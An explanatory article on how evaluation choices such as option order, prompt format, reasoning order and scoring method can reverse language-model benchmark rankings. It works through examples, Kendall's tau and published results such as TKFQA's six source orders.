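# Why benchmarks run in a single configuration can reverse model rankings: evidence from changing the order of inputs and of reasoning

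## What is a test configuration, and when does a ranking reverse?

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions with known correct answers. Evaluators put the questions to several models and rank them by accuracy, the share of questions each model gets right. Companies advertise with these rankings, and developers use them to decide which training data to keep. But a benchmark fixes only the questions and the answers. Evaluators must still choose the order of the answer options, the wording around the question, whether the model may reason before it answers, and the rule a program uses to identify the model's answer. They usually make these choices once and publish the resulting ranking, but equally reasonable choices sometimes produce a different one.

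An *item* is one benchmark question with its correct answer. A *configuration* is one complete set of choices about how to pose and score items: input order, prompt format, order of reasoning and answer, and scoring method. A *harness* is the software that turns items into prompts, runs the model and scores its answers. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe a widely used harness that they maintain. Each benchmark in this harness has a short configuration file, and editing two lines of it switches the benchmark from one common prompt style to another.

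### One item, from dataset to score

In an invented example, a dataset item consists of a question ("Which gas do plants take in during photosynthesis?"), a list of four options (oxygen, carbon dioxide, nitrogen, hydrogen) and a number that marks the second option as correct. The harness has to turn this record into text.

The options need an order, and four options can be ordered in 24 ways. The order in which a prompt presents options, premises, documents, tables or images is called the *input arrangement*. A harness that shuffles the options must also map the answer back. For example, if the correct answer is carbon dioxide and it was moved to slot C, the harness must count "C" as correct. The dataset's own order may not be neutral, because it can follow a pattern. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026), a study of 26 configurations, built 679 four-option items from TruthfulQA,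 a benchmark about common misconceptions. In the original order, the correct answer came first in all 679.

The evaluator also chooses how to label the options ("A.", "(A)", "1." or no label) and what instruction to give with the question. The evaluator may put solved examples before the question; a test with five examples is called "five-shot", and one with none is "zero-shot". Examples matter most for base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained to follow instructions, because a short prompt alone may not make the task clear to them. The configuration also includes *reasoning order*, which is whether the model writes its reasoning before or after its answer, or in which direction it must follow a chain of facts. An evaluator can ask for step-by-step reasoning, or prevent it by limiting the length of the answer. Parupudi capped each answer at eight tokens (a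 token is a word or a piece of one), which is enough for a letter and little else. Finally, the evaluator chooses settings such as the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token.

Evaluators differ on these points even for simple benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, a newsletter post from a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compares how four code libraries pose the 198 multiple-choice questions of GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark:

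| Library | Option labels | Asks for step-by-step reasoning | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI lm-evaluation-harness | (A) | yes | 0.0 (models behind an API) |
| OpenAI simple-evals | A) | yes | 0.5 |
| OpenAI gpt-oss | (A) | no | 1.0 |
| Groq openbench | A) | no | 0.5 |

Such differences do not always matter much. When Epoch AI ran OpenAI's gpt-oss model with different prompts and temperatures, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%. The gap was about twelve questions, and repeated runs of a single set-up varied by as much. Epoch AI thinks the prompt now has little effect on reasoning models in benchmarks this simple, though it used to matter more. For its own leaderboard, Epoch AI asks models to reason before answering, gives no solved examples, leaves the system prompt empty and keeps each model's default temperature. The temperature can therefore differ between models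 even within this one configuration.

### Two ways to score an answer

In one scoring method, the model writes a reply and a program searches it for the answer. Parupudi's program looks for a standalone letter from A to D, or a digit from 1 to 4 if the options are numbered, and marks the item wrong if it finds none. A model that replies "carbon dioxide" to the photosynthesis question therefore scores zero on it. Biderman and colleagues warn that without the extraction code and the model's outputs, outsiders cannot easily tell a wrong answer from a right one in the wrong format. Some evaluators have a second language model judge whether the reply matches the correct answer.

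The other method, likelihood scoring, needs no written reply. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, so the harness can append each option to the prompt and compute how probable that continuation is. For a prompt x and an option a made of tokens a₁ to aₘ,

log P(a | x) = log P(a₁ | x) + log P(a₂ | x, a₁) + … + log P(aₘ | x, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁),

and the option with the highest value counts as the model's answer.

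Suppose "oxygen" is a single token with probability 0.20, "carbon" has probability 0.30, and "dioxide" has probability 0.60 after "carbon". Carbon dioxide then has probability 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 and scores lower than oxygen. Long options often lose this way because each additional token multiplies the probability by another number below one. Many evaluators therefore divide the log-likelihood by the option's length. Per token, oxygen then scores −1.61 and carbon dioxide −0.86, so the harness now marks the model correct, although the model and prompt are the same. Another correction subtracts the option's log-probability without the question, which removes the advantage of phrases that are common in any context.

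Likelihood scoring can also differ in which strings it compares. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, distinguish three forms. In the cloze form, the prompt contains only the question, and the harness compares the full option texts, so the order of the options cannot matter. In the multiple-choice form, the prompt lists the options with letters, and the harness compares only the letters. The hybrid form lists the options without letters and compares their full texts. The choice of form can determine whether a model scores above chance. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Biderman and colleagues measured 72.4% for the model GPT-NeoX-20B in cloze form and 26.5% in multiple-choice form, which is about what guessing among four options gives. After reading the model's completions, they attributed the drop to its failure to follow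 the lettered format.

Scoring generated answers is closer to how people use chatbots, while researchers can use likelihoods to rank base models that are too weak to write a usable reply. The choice often depends on access, because many commercial interfaces do not return the probabilities that likelihood scoring needs.

### When the order of two models reverses

A *rank reversal* occurs when one model scores higher than another on the same items in one configuration but lower in a second. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, use the term for an estimated ranking that contradicts the true one. The definition here requires only two sets of scores, so a reversal does not show which order is right, if either is.

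Suppose one model leads another by g points in the first configuration. If the leader's score changes by u points in the second configuration and the other model's score changes by v, the ranking reverses exactly when the difference between those changes, v − u, is greater than g.

Four invented models show how this plays out. In the first configuration Ash scores 84, Birch 80, Cedar 75 and Elm 68. In the second Ash scores 71, Birch 79, Cedar 74 and Elm 62. Four models make six pairs:

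| Pair | Lead of the first-named model, configuration 1 | Lead, configuration 2 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash, Birch | +4 | −8 | reversed |
| Ash, Cedar | +9 | −3 | reversed |
| Ash, Elm | +16 | +9 | kept |
| Birch, Cedar | +5 | +5 | kept |
| Birch, Elm | +12 | +17 | kept |
| Cedar, Elm | +7 | +12 | kept |

Birch and Cedar each lose one point, so their order stays the same. A configuration that lowered every model's score by the same amount, even thirty points, would not change the ranking.

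Ash loses twelve points more than Birch or Cedar, and seven more than Elm. Because the scores change by different amounts, the order can change, but only where a model's extra loss exceeds its original lead. Large, uneven changes can leave a ranking almost intact. Biderman and colleagues ran five models on ARC-Challenge, the harder companion of ARC-Easy, in cloze form and with letters. Mixtral-8x7B rose from 56.7% to 81.3% while Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, yet nine of the ten pairs kept their order, because the two models that gained were already in front. In the other pair, Falcon-7B led GPT-NeoX-20B by 2.2 points in cloze form and trailed it by 0.7 with letters. Each of those scores has a margin of error of at least 2.5 points, so this reversal is weak evidence of a real change in order.

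A new option order can also change a model's answers without changing its accuracy. If the model loses fifty items and gains fifty others, its leaderboard score stays the same. With one prompt, gemma4-31b, one of the models Parupudi tested, scored between 87.3% and 88.6% in each of six option orders, but it was right in all six on only 80.3% of the 3,679 items. So even in its worst order, about 260 of its correct answers became wrong in at least one other order. Finding such changes requires item-by-item records and a separate measure such as the flip rate, the share of items on which a model's answer changes in at least one of the tested orders.

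### Counting reversed pairs with Kendall's tau

With more than a few models, a single number for the agreement between two rankings is useful. Kendall's tau compares the rankings pair by pair. Let P be the number of pairs that stand in the same order in both rankings and Q the number that stand in opposite orders. Without ties,

tau = (P − Q) / (P + Q).

Identical rankings give 1 and exactly opposite rankings give −1. Write N for the total number of pairs, which is n(n − 1)/2 for n models. Since P = N − Q, tau equals (N − 2Q)/N, or 1 − 2Q/N, and rearranging gives the share of reversed pairs:

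Q/N = (1 − tau)/2.

For the four invented models, P is 4 and Q is 2, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. The share of reversed pairs is therefore (1 − 0.33)/2, or one third. A tau of 0 means that half the pairs have reversed. Tied scores complicate the formula and make this conversion only approximate.

Tau does not depend on where in the ranking the reversals occur. In the example, Ash drops from first place to third. If the second configuration had instead produced the order Ash, Cedar, Elm, Birch, two pairs would still have reversed and tau would still be 0.33, but Ash would have stayed first. Someone who only wants to know which model is best also needs to look at the top of the ranking.

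Qian and colleagues trained small Norwegian models on different text collections and scored six of them in two set-ups. Tau between the two rankings was −0.6, so the share of reversed pairs was (1 + 0.6)/2, or 80%, which is 12 of the 15 pairs. The collection that came first in one set-up came last in the other, so a developer choosing training data would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two. The set-ups differed in five respects, including the form of the question, the length correction and the way of averaging over tasks, so the comparison doesn't show which of the five caused the reversals.

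### Where the question came from

Two papers measured how the format and wording of prompts affect models' scores and rankings. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the wording fixed and varied only separators, spacing, capitals and the numbering of options, across 53 tasks. The accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 points between equivalent formats, and a format that worked well for one model often did not work well for another. Sclar and colleagues counted a reversal only if one model led by at least two points in one format and trailed by at least two in another. When LLaMA-2-13B or the much larger LLaMA-2-70B had such a lead over the other, a second format reversed it with a probability of 0.14, and in 76% of those reversals both leads were statistically significant. Mizrahi, Kaplan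 and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, varied the wording instead, using 20 models and 39 tasks in all, with around 200 paraphrased instructions for most tasks. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first under one paraphrase and ninth under another, and 15 of the 25 tasks with machine-written paraphrases had at least one pair of paraphrases with a negative tau. Two hundred paraphrases make almost 20,000 pairs, and each score was based on 100 items, so the least similar pair of rankings was bound to differ greatly. These worst cases show that wording can reverse a ranking, but they are weak evidence of how often it does.

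Later work traced part of the effect to scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that relabelling the options of ARC-Challenge from letters to numbers completely reversed the order of four open models, a tau of −1. Across twelve prompt templates, the average rank correlation for these models was 0.30 with likelihood scoring and 0.92 when a second language model judged the written answers. Both averages use Spearman's correlation, a different measure from tau, so the conversion above does not apply to them.

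## Why does the order of a prompt help one model more than another?

To isolate the unequal score changes that can reverse a ranking, statisticians write the score of model m in configuration c as a sum of four parts:

score(m, c) = overall mean + model effect(m) + configuration effect(c) + interaction(m, c)

The overall mean is the average of every score in the comparison. The model effect is the difference between one model's average and that mean, and the configuration effect is the same difference for one configuration's average. The interaction is the number of points that a particular model gains or loses in a particular configuration beyond these two effects.

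Subtracting model B's score from model A's in the same configuration removes the overall mean and the configuration effect, because both scores contain them:

score(A, c) − score(B, c) = [model effect(A) − model effect(B)] + [interaction(A, c) − interaction(B, c)]

The difference between the model effects is the same in every configuration, so only the interaction can change which model leads.

Suppose A scores 80 with one input order and 74 with another, while B scores 78 and 77. The overall mean is 77.25, and the other parts are:

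| Model and order | Model effect | Configuration effect | Interaction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, order 1 | −0.25 | +1.75 | +1.25 | 80 |
| A, order 2 | −0.25 | −1.75 | −1.25 | 74 |
| B, order 1 | +0.25 | +1.75 | −1.25 | 78 |
| B, order 2 | +0.25 | −1.75 | +1.25 | 77 |

A leads B by 2 points in order 1 and trails by 3 in order 2. The model effects alone would put B half a point ahead in both orders, but the interaction between model and order shifts the gap 2.5 points towards A in order 1 and 2.5 points towards B in order 2. Although B averages 77.5 to A's 77, an evaluator who ran only order 1 would rank A first. Adding a third order that suited A could give A the higher average.

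The interaction is what remains after the separate effects of model and order are removed, so it also includes chance and the limits of the scale (a model that already scores near zero can't fall much further). But researchers have found several ways that order itself affects some models more than others.

### Preference for a position or a label

When a model cannot work out an answer, it often favours a particular slot or letter. A simplified calculation shows how this can reverse a ranking. Let k be the share of items that a model answers correctly in any order. On the rest it picks slot j with probability qⱼ, and the correct answer stands in slot j on a share pⱼ of them. With four options,

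accuracy = k + (1 − k)(p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + p₃q₃ + p₄q₄).

If the correct answers are spread evenly across the four slots, every p is 1/4. The q's add up to one, so the last bracket is also 1/4, regardless of how the model's guesses are distributed. Suppose an invented model, Fir, has k = 0.6 and picks the first slot in 70% of its guesses, while another, Oak, has k = 0.7 and picks it in 10%. With evenly spread answers, Fir scores 70% and Oak 77.5%. If the correct answer always comes first, as in the original order of Parupudi's TruthfulQA items, Fir scores 88% and Oak 73%.

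In an ordinary multiple-choice prompt, the second option is also option B, so a preference for the position looks the same as a preference for the letter. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) separated the two. Shuffling the letters, so that B could label any position, barely changed the bias, while removing them notably reduced it. The paper therefore identifies preference for the letter as a primary cause, although the remaining bias varied with the model and the task. For two Llama 2 models, removing the letters slightly increased the bias on two of three benchmarks, perhaps because their preferences for position and letter had partly cancelled each other out.

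Newer work on legal questions suggests the opposite. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave three models the options of 400 items without the questions, and put the correct answer in each of the four slots in turn. If nothing in the options gives the answer away, a model's accuracy with the answer in slot j is how often it picks slot j, and the four accuracies must add up to one. For Amazon's Nova Pro they added up to 1.085, an average of 27%, which is not clearly different from guessing. Its accuracy still depended on the slot, so it did prefer some slots to others. On these items, the bias depended mainly on the slot and less on the label.

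These experiments change the slot or the label directly, so they show that both preferences exist, but not why models acquire different ones. The differences can be large, and they matter most on hard items, as the factor (1 − k) suggests. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested models that read images as well as text. As the options became harder to tell apart, LLaVA-v1.5-13B relied more heavily on particular letters, while InternVL2_5-8B stayed fairly balanced.

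Benchmark builders can add to the problem by letting a model write the questions. According to *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), Llama models often put the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tend towards B, and nearly all models underuse D. The p's in the formula are then unequal unless the builder shuffles the options.

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models have weaker position preferences, and that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduces the preference in almost all models. Adding solved examples is less reliable because the effect depends on the model. One set of five examples made performance more even across the slots for most models, but less even for Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-30B-MoE and DeepSeek-V3.2.

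### Left-to-right attention

In decoder-only language models, which include most current ones, a rule called the causal mask prevents each token from drawing on later ones. If a prompt gives the answer options before a reading passage, the model's internal representation of each option contains no information from the passage. The model can combine the two only afterwards, when it produces its answer.

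Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested 21 decoder-only models of up to 9 billion parameters on four reading benchmarks. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with the passage last. They considered three explanations for the gap and ruled out all but the causal mask. Unfamiliarity with the passage-last format was not enough to explain it, because adding five solved examples raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. Nor were models forgetting the options while reading the passage, since they could repeat 94.7% of them with the passage last and 93.5% with it first.

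Several interventions support this explanation. Repeating the options after the passage, so that the model could process them using information from the passage, raised passage-last accuracy in all 21 models, by 8.2 points on average. Copying the options' internal representations from a passage-first run into a passage-last run added 6.0 points on average, though six models got worse. Ok and Lee also blocked the model from using the passage when processing the options in passage-first prompts, and accuracy fell to 42.5%. That is well below the ordinary passage-last score, so the block probably disrupts other processing too.

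Prompt order had little effect on models that aren't restricted to reading left to right. Flan-T5 models, which read the whole prompt in both directions, lost only 2.3 points on average. The two versions of Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model with some two-way attention, changed by −1.5 and +0.4 points. Ok and Lee also cite older two-way models such as BERT, whose average gap was almost zero. But these models scored about 22% on questions with four options, so they were guessing and had no accuracy above chance to lose.

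The experiments make a strong case that left-to-right processing lowers scores when the passage comes last. But all 21 models have the causal mask that imposes this processing, and an equal loss for all of them would be a configuration effect that leaves their ranking unchanged. Rankings reverse only when some models lose more than others. On RACE-M, a set of 1,436 middle-school reading questions, moving the passage from first to last lowered Qwen2.5-3B from 87.3% to 55.9% and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 86.1% to 64.9%, so Qwen went from 1.2 points ahead to 9 behind. Its original lead is small enough to be chance. The reversal is clearer between two Llama models on RACE-H, the 3,498-question high-school set. Llama-3.2-3B led the smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by 2.7 points with the passage first and trailed it by 3.6 with the passage last. Each lead is more than twice its standard error if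 the two scores are treated as independent. Twenty-one models make 210 pairs, so a few such reversals could arise by chance, but this pair also reversed on RACE-M.

Why some models lose more than others is still unclear. Ok and Lee rule out instruction tuning as the cause of the general loss, because base models lose 14.7 points on average and their tuned versions lose 14.1. The difference is much larger within some pairs. On RACE-M, tuning reduced Gemma-2-9B's loss by 15.4 points and increased Llama-3.2-1B's by 8.6. The untuned Llama model's loss was small partly because it scored only 38.4% to begin with, which was already close to guessing.

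Letting a model reason before answering recovers much of the loss, because its written reasoning comes after the whole prompt and can draw on all of it. With Gemini 3 Flash Preview's built-in thinking turned off, the gap shrank from 11.8 points to 2.0 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

The causal mask is less useful for predicting how the order of documents within a prompt affects a model. In *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025) used 2,417 questions that require facts from two to four documents, and placed those documents either in the order of the reasoning or in reverse. The scores of eight decoder-only models without task-specific training changed by about two points at most, in no consistent direction, although the reverse order should have lowered them if the mask were decisive. Most of the Flan-T5 models, which have two-way attention, did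 better when the documents followed the order of the reasoning. Huang and colleagues suspect that Flan-T5's training data explains this difference.

### Facts in the order of use

Some problems require a chain of steps, and the prompt may or may not give the facts in the order in which the steps need them. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, made this effect widely known. They wrote logic problems with invented words, such as "If fum, then wozz", and asked models to prove a conclusion step by step. An answer counted only if the whole proof was valid. They measured each arrangement by its Kendall's tau with the order of the proof, so here tau compares two orders of rules and not two rankings of models. These are the accuracies on 200 problems that needed twelve rules:

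| Order of the rules | GPT-4-turbo | PaLM 2-L | GPT-3.5-turbo | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof order (tau 1) | 96.5% | 88.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% |
| Partly shuffled (tau 0.5) | 76.0% | 74.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Shuffled (tau 0) | 82.0% | 65.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Partly reversed (tau −0.5) | 84.5% | 59.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Reversed (tau −1) | 84.0% | 57.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

All four models did best when the rules followed the order of the proof. On shorter problems, the two weaker models fell from over 65% to below 25% when the order changed. The models handled the other orders differently. PaLM 2-L did worst with fully reversed rules, losing more than 30 points, while GPT-4-turbo did slightly better with them than with shuffled rules, perhaps because it could work backwards from the conclusion. GPT-4-turbo's lead over PaLM 2-L therefore ranged from 1.5 to 26.5 points depending on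 the order, but PaLM 2-L never overtook it. GPT-3.5-turbo's lead over Gemini 1.0 Pro shrank from 13.5 points to about one, mainly because neither score could fall below zero.

Chen and colleagues also reordered the sentences of 220 school arithmetic problems. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0% for GPT-4-turbo, from 86.4% to 79.5% for PaLM 2-L, from 80.5% to 69.1% for Gemini 1.0 Pro and from 67.3% to 51.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo, but the ranking stayed the same. These drops probably overstate the effect of a random reordering, because the annotators searched for orders that made a model fail and used those that didn't change the correct answer.

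In another logic task, the same change in order helped some models and hurt others. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested inferences from a general rule with exceptions ("birds fly") and a fact about one individual. In one type of inference, the individual lacks the expected property. When the prompt for this type contained no solved examples, GPT-4o models did better if the fact about the individual came before the rule. GPT-4 Turbo models did worse, and one version fell below chance.

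In *The Curse of Verbalization*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) propose, as a general explanation, that models learn from human text to discuss information in the order it appears, which hurts their performance when a solution needs a different order. Their pilot used Befunge, an obscure programming language in which arrows set the direction a program runs. GPT-4o had to predict the output of short one-line programs, 200 for each of five patterns of movement. It did best when the program ran only from left to right, and much worse when the program started at the right-hand end or changed direction several times. However, backward programs also require spelling words in reverse, which is itself hard for models that process text in multi-letter tokens, so the pilot does not isolate the effect of the order of information.

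The main experiment used mathematics problems from GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition problems) and AIME (a harder competition). Zhou and colleagues chose problems whose conditions were not already in the order the solution used them. They used one prompt to extract the conditions from the solution in that order. GPT-4o then rewrote each problem with the conditions in that order or in reverse, without seeing the solution. Each model tried every version up to 15 times. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right, while major@k requires most of them to be right.

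Zhou and colleagues plot these accuracies as curves and describe their direction:

| Model | Problems | Order of use, against original | Reverse order, against original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | GSM8K | better | generally worse |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | MATH | better | slightly better |
| GPT-4o | AIME | better | slightly better |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | AIME | better | generally worse |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MATH, AIME | better on pass@k, little change on major@k | worse on pass@k, little change on major@k |

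The order of use clearly helped. It may suit the way models process text, or it may give away part of the solution by revealing which condition to use next. If the first is the main reason, the reverse order should hurt, but it hurt less than the order of use helped, and in two cases it did not hurt at all. The experiment also does not show a reversal between models, because most of them worked on different problems or under different limits on answer length.

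To test the explanation, Zhou and colleagues gave twelve models 300 nonsense problems each and measured how far the order of the invented terms in the reply departed from their order in the problem. Scores ran from 0.425 for Mixtral-8x7B to 0.788 for a Qwen3 reasoning model, and models ranked better for coding on the LMArena leaderboard tended to score higher (a correlation of −0.87 with rank, where 1 is best). This evidence is indirect, and the measure also rises when a model repeats terms without reordering them. In Zhou and colleagues' own example, "abc" followed by "aabbcc" scores 0.5. Long replies from reasoning models may therefore look flexible because they repeat themselves. Experiments support the benefit of a helpful order, but the habit of following the prompt's order is still only an inferred cause. Chen and colleagues likewise left open whether the effect comes from model design,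 training objectives or training data.

### Does training on shuffled orders help?

If models learn their order preferences from data, training on many orders might remove them. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does*, trained three models on logic problems, with and without an extra copy of each problem in which the premises were shuffled. They then tested the models on problems in the original order and in shuffled order. Averaged over three datasets, the results were:

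| Model | Training | Original order | Shuffled order | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | without shuffled copies | 62.9% | 61.8% | 1.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | with shuffled copies | 70.7% | 69.0% | 1.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | without shuffled copies | 54.9% | 52.9% | 2.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | with shuffled copies | 63.1% | 62.6% | 0.5 |
| Mistral-7B | without shuffled copies | 44.2% | 44.5% | −0.2 |
| Mistral-7B | with shuffled copies | 58.7% | 58.4% | 0.3 |

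The shuffled copies raised accuracy by 7 to 14 points, and a comparison at equal numbers of training steps suggests that the extra data alone does not explain the gain. He and colleagues conclude that shuffling also reduces order sensitivity, but the reduction was clear only in Llama-2-13B. Order sensitivity was low in all three models from the start, which leaves little room to detect an improvement.

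Other attempts to train models on shuffled problems had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues trained three models on 1,000 problems per dataset, with the conditions in each problem out of order. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 77.2% to 82.5%, but Mixtral-8x7B fell from 61.4% to 54.4% and Gemma-3 from 71.9% to 70.2%. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) found that shuffling hurt models that must answer without writing out their steps. Models trained on a fixed premise order solved five-step problems almost perfectly, while those trained on varying orders reached only about 40%.

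Training on varied orders can even create a preference for one order. Huang and colleagues trained eight decoder-only models on documents whose order was unrelated to the reasoning. After this training, all eight scored 1.0 to 3.7 points higher with documents in reasoning order and 1.4 to 4.3 points lower with the reverse order. Replacing the causal mask with two-way attention during training reduced these differences in most models.

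A model may answer well in every order while still representing the orders differently. In *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Tao (2026) gave 16 small models chains of function values, such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, in 50 different orders. The more accurate models represented the orders more distinctly, with rank correlations between 0.62 and 0.86 in three versions of the task. In the version with the longest chains, the correlation became inconclusive once Tao controlled for model size. A correlation across 16 models also cannot show that tracking order improves the answers.

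## Do rankings change when the inputs are rearranged?

Rearranging the inputs in a prompt can change which model ranks first, mostly when the leading models have close scores. The clearest case comes from *Counterfactual Benchmarking and Training for Factuality Consistency and Order-Robust Grounded Reasoning* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Each question in its benchmark, TKFQA, comes with a table, a text and a knowledge graph (a list of facts that each link two entities by a named relation). Chu and colleagues tested 14 models on all six possible orders of these sources.

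### How TKFQA makes a model use the prompt

TKFQA draws on Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata, so a model could answer many questions from memory. To prevent this, Chu and colleagues alter one fact in each source, and the altered facts form a chain. In their example, the France row of a table lists London as the capital instead of Paris. The text then places London in the USA instead of the United Kingdom, and the graph alters a fact about the USA. A model that follows the prompt goes from France to London to the USA and reaches that last fact, while one that relies on memory goes from France to Paris and misses it.

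Each chain produces two questions. One starts in the table and passes through the text to the graph, where the answer is the altered entity. The other starts in the graph and passes through the text to the table, where the answer is another entity in the altered row, such as France. The 5,065 chains give 10,130 questions, of which 1,012 form the test set. An average test prompt has about 8,300 tokens. The table takes up 800 of them, and the text and the graph take up more than 3,600 each, so changing the order of the three moves some facts by thousands of tokens.

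Reviewers checked the questions by hand, but some may still be ambiguous. One published example asks which country the winner of an Olympic event competed for. The correct answer, based on the altered graph, is Saint Lucia, but both the question and the text describe the winner as representing the United States. GPT-5 wrote that the graph listed the United States and got the item wrong. So a wrong answer on TKFQA can come from another part of the prompt as well as from the model's memory.

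### The leader depends on the order

An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference answer. These were the four best models in each order, with their accuracy in per cent:

| Order of sources | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table, text, graph | DeepSeek-V4-Flash 84.66 | o3 84.50 | Gemini-2.5-Flash 84.20 | DeepSeek-V3.2 83.05 |
| Table, graph, text | o3 86.25 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash 84.87 | Gemini-2.5-Flash 84.68 | DeepSeek-V3.2 82.24 |
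| Text, table, graph | o3 85.63 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash 83.90 | Gemini-2.5-Flash 83.30 | DeepSeek-V3.2 82.25 |
| Text, graph, table | DeepSeek-V4-Flash 85.44 | o3 84.75 | Gemini-2.5-Flash 83.64 | DeepSeek-V3.2 82.60 |
| Graph, text, table | DeepSeek-V4-Flash 86.64 | Gemini-2.5-Flash 85.55 | o4-mini 84.25 | o3 83.88 |
| Graph, table, text | DeepSeek-V4-Flash 85.57 | Gemini-2.5-Flash 85.48 | o3 85.13 | o4-mini 84.25 |

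DeepSeek-V4-Flash leads in four of the six input orders and o3 leads in the other two. Their averages over all six are nearly equal, at 85.18% and 85.02%. When the order changes from table-graph-text to graph-text-table, o3 loses 2.4 points and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gains 1.8. As a result, o3 goes from 1.4 points ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 2.8 points behind it and falls to fourth place.

The position of the graph explains much of the change in rankings. Five models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Flash and o4-mini, score higher in both graph-first orders than in any other order. OpenAI's o3 does not follow this pattern, and its lowest score comes in one of the graph-first orders, which is why several models catch up with it there. Two smaller open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, score highest in the three orders where the text comes before the graph.

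Further down, the ranking is steadier. Fourteen models make 91 pairs, and only seven pairs ever reverse. All seven reverse between the text-table-graph and graph-text-table rankings, which gives a Kendall's tau of 1 − 14/91, or 0.85, between those two rankings. In each of the seven pairs, the two models' averages across the six orders are within 2.8 points of each other, and some of the gaps are so few questions that chance may explain them. Qwen3-8B's score varies the most, from 44.6% to 54.4%, but it comes last in every order because the next model is always more than nine points ahead.

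The 14 models also may not all have answered the same questions. Apart from rounding, every score of o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 is a multiple of 0.125 points, a pattern that a test of 800 questions would produce but a test of 1,012 would not. If these three models answered a smaller set, their scores and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's are partly based on different questions. The changes in o3's own score from one order to another would still be valid.

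Chen and colleagues found that models solve logic problems best when the rules come in the order they are used. In TKFQA, the table-text-graph order suits one direction of reasoning and the graph-text-table order suits the other. About half of the questions go in each direction, and Chu and colleagues do not report the two sets of results separately, so a gain on one half and a loss on the other could cancel out in the published averages. The rankings for a single direction may therefore change more than the combined ranking.

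Two ways of training the same model show a larger reversal. Chu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on TKFQA with their own method, which restarts the position numbers in each source and lets the sources interact only through added trainable vectors. This version scored between 90.67% and 90.83% in all six orders. They also trained the model with the two-way attention that Huang and colleagues studied, and that version scored from 83.67% to 92.33%. It beat the first version by at least 1.5 points in its best order and trailed it by at least 7 in its worst. With the three other models they trained, two-way attention did not score higher in any order.

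### Scoring the reasoning chain

A model can reach the right answer through a wrong step. With a separate prompt, Chu and colleagues asked each model to write out its reasoning and name the entity it found in each source. They then compared these entities with the reference chain. The table gives six-order averages for the eight models with the best answer scores, with each model's rank among all 14 in brackets:

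| Model | Correct answers | Correct chain | Lowest and highest chain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85.2% (1) | 65.1% (6) | 62.3–67.6% |
| o3 | 85.0% (2) | 79.9% (1) | 79.1–80.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 84.5% (3) | 78.5% (2) | 75.7–80.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.8% (4) | 71.8% (3) | 69.2–75.1% |
| o4-mini | 82.2% (5) | 70.9% (4) | 68.2–72.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 79.3% (6) | 65.9% (5) | 64.0–68.6% |
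| Grok-4.3 | 78.8% (7) | 34.7% (11) | 31.0–41.3% |
| GPT-5 | 76.8% (8) | 52.5% (8) | 50.8–54.9% |

Scoring the chain changes the ranking more than any reordering of the sources. The two average rankings disagree on 14 of the 91 pairs (a tau of 0.69), compared with 7 for the two least similar orders. DeepSeek-V4-Flash drops from first to sixth, and Grok-4.3 falls by 44 points. The leader of the chain ranking also depends on the order, with o3 first in four orders and Gemini-2.5-Flash first by less than half a point in the two that start with the graph.

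For some models, the order of the sources affects the chain score more than the answer score. Grok-4.3's chain score varies by 10 points and its answer score by only 2. But only five pairs of models reverse on the chain score, because the models' chain scores are further apart than their answer scores.

The chain score partly depends on how a model fills in the requested form. In the Olympic example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered correctly but lost credit for its first step, where it named an athlete from the question instead of the event. It had evidently identified the event, because it used the event in its next step. The prompt also contains a worked example that runs from table to text to graph, an order that suits only half of the questions. Grok-4.3's low score could therefore come from misreading the format as well as from faulty reasoning.

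### When the sources disagree

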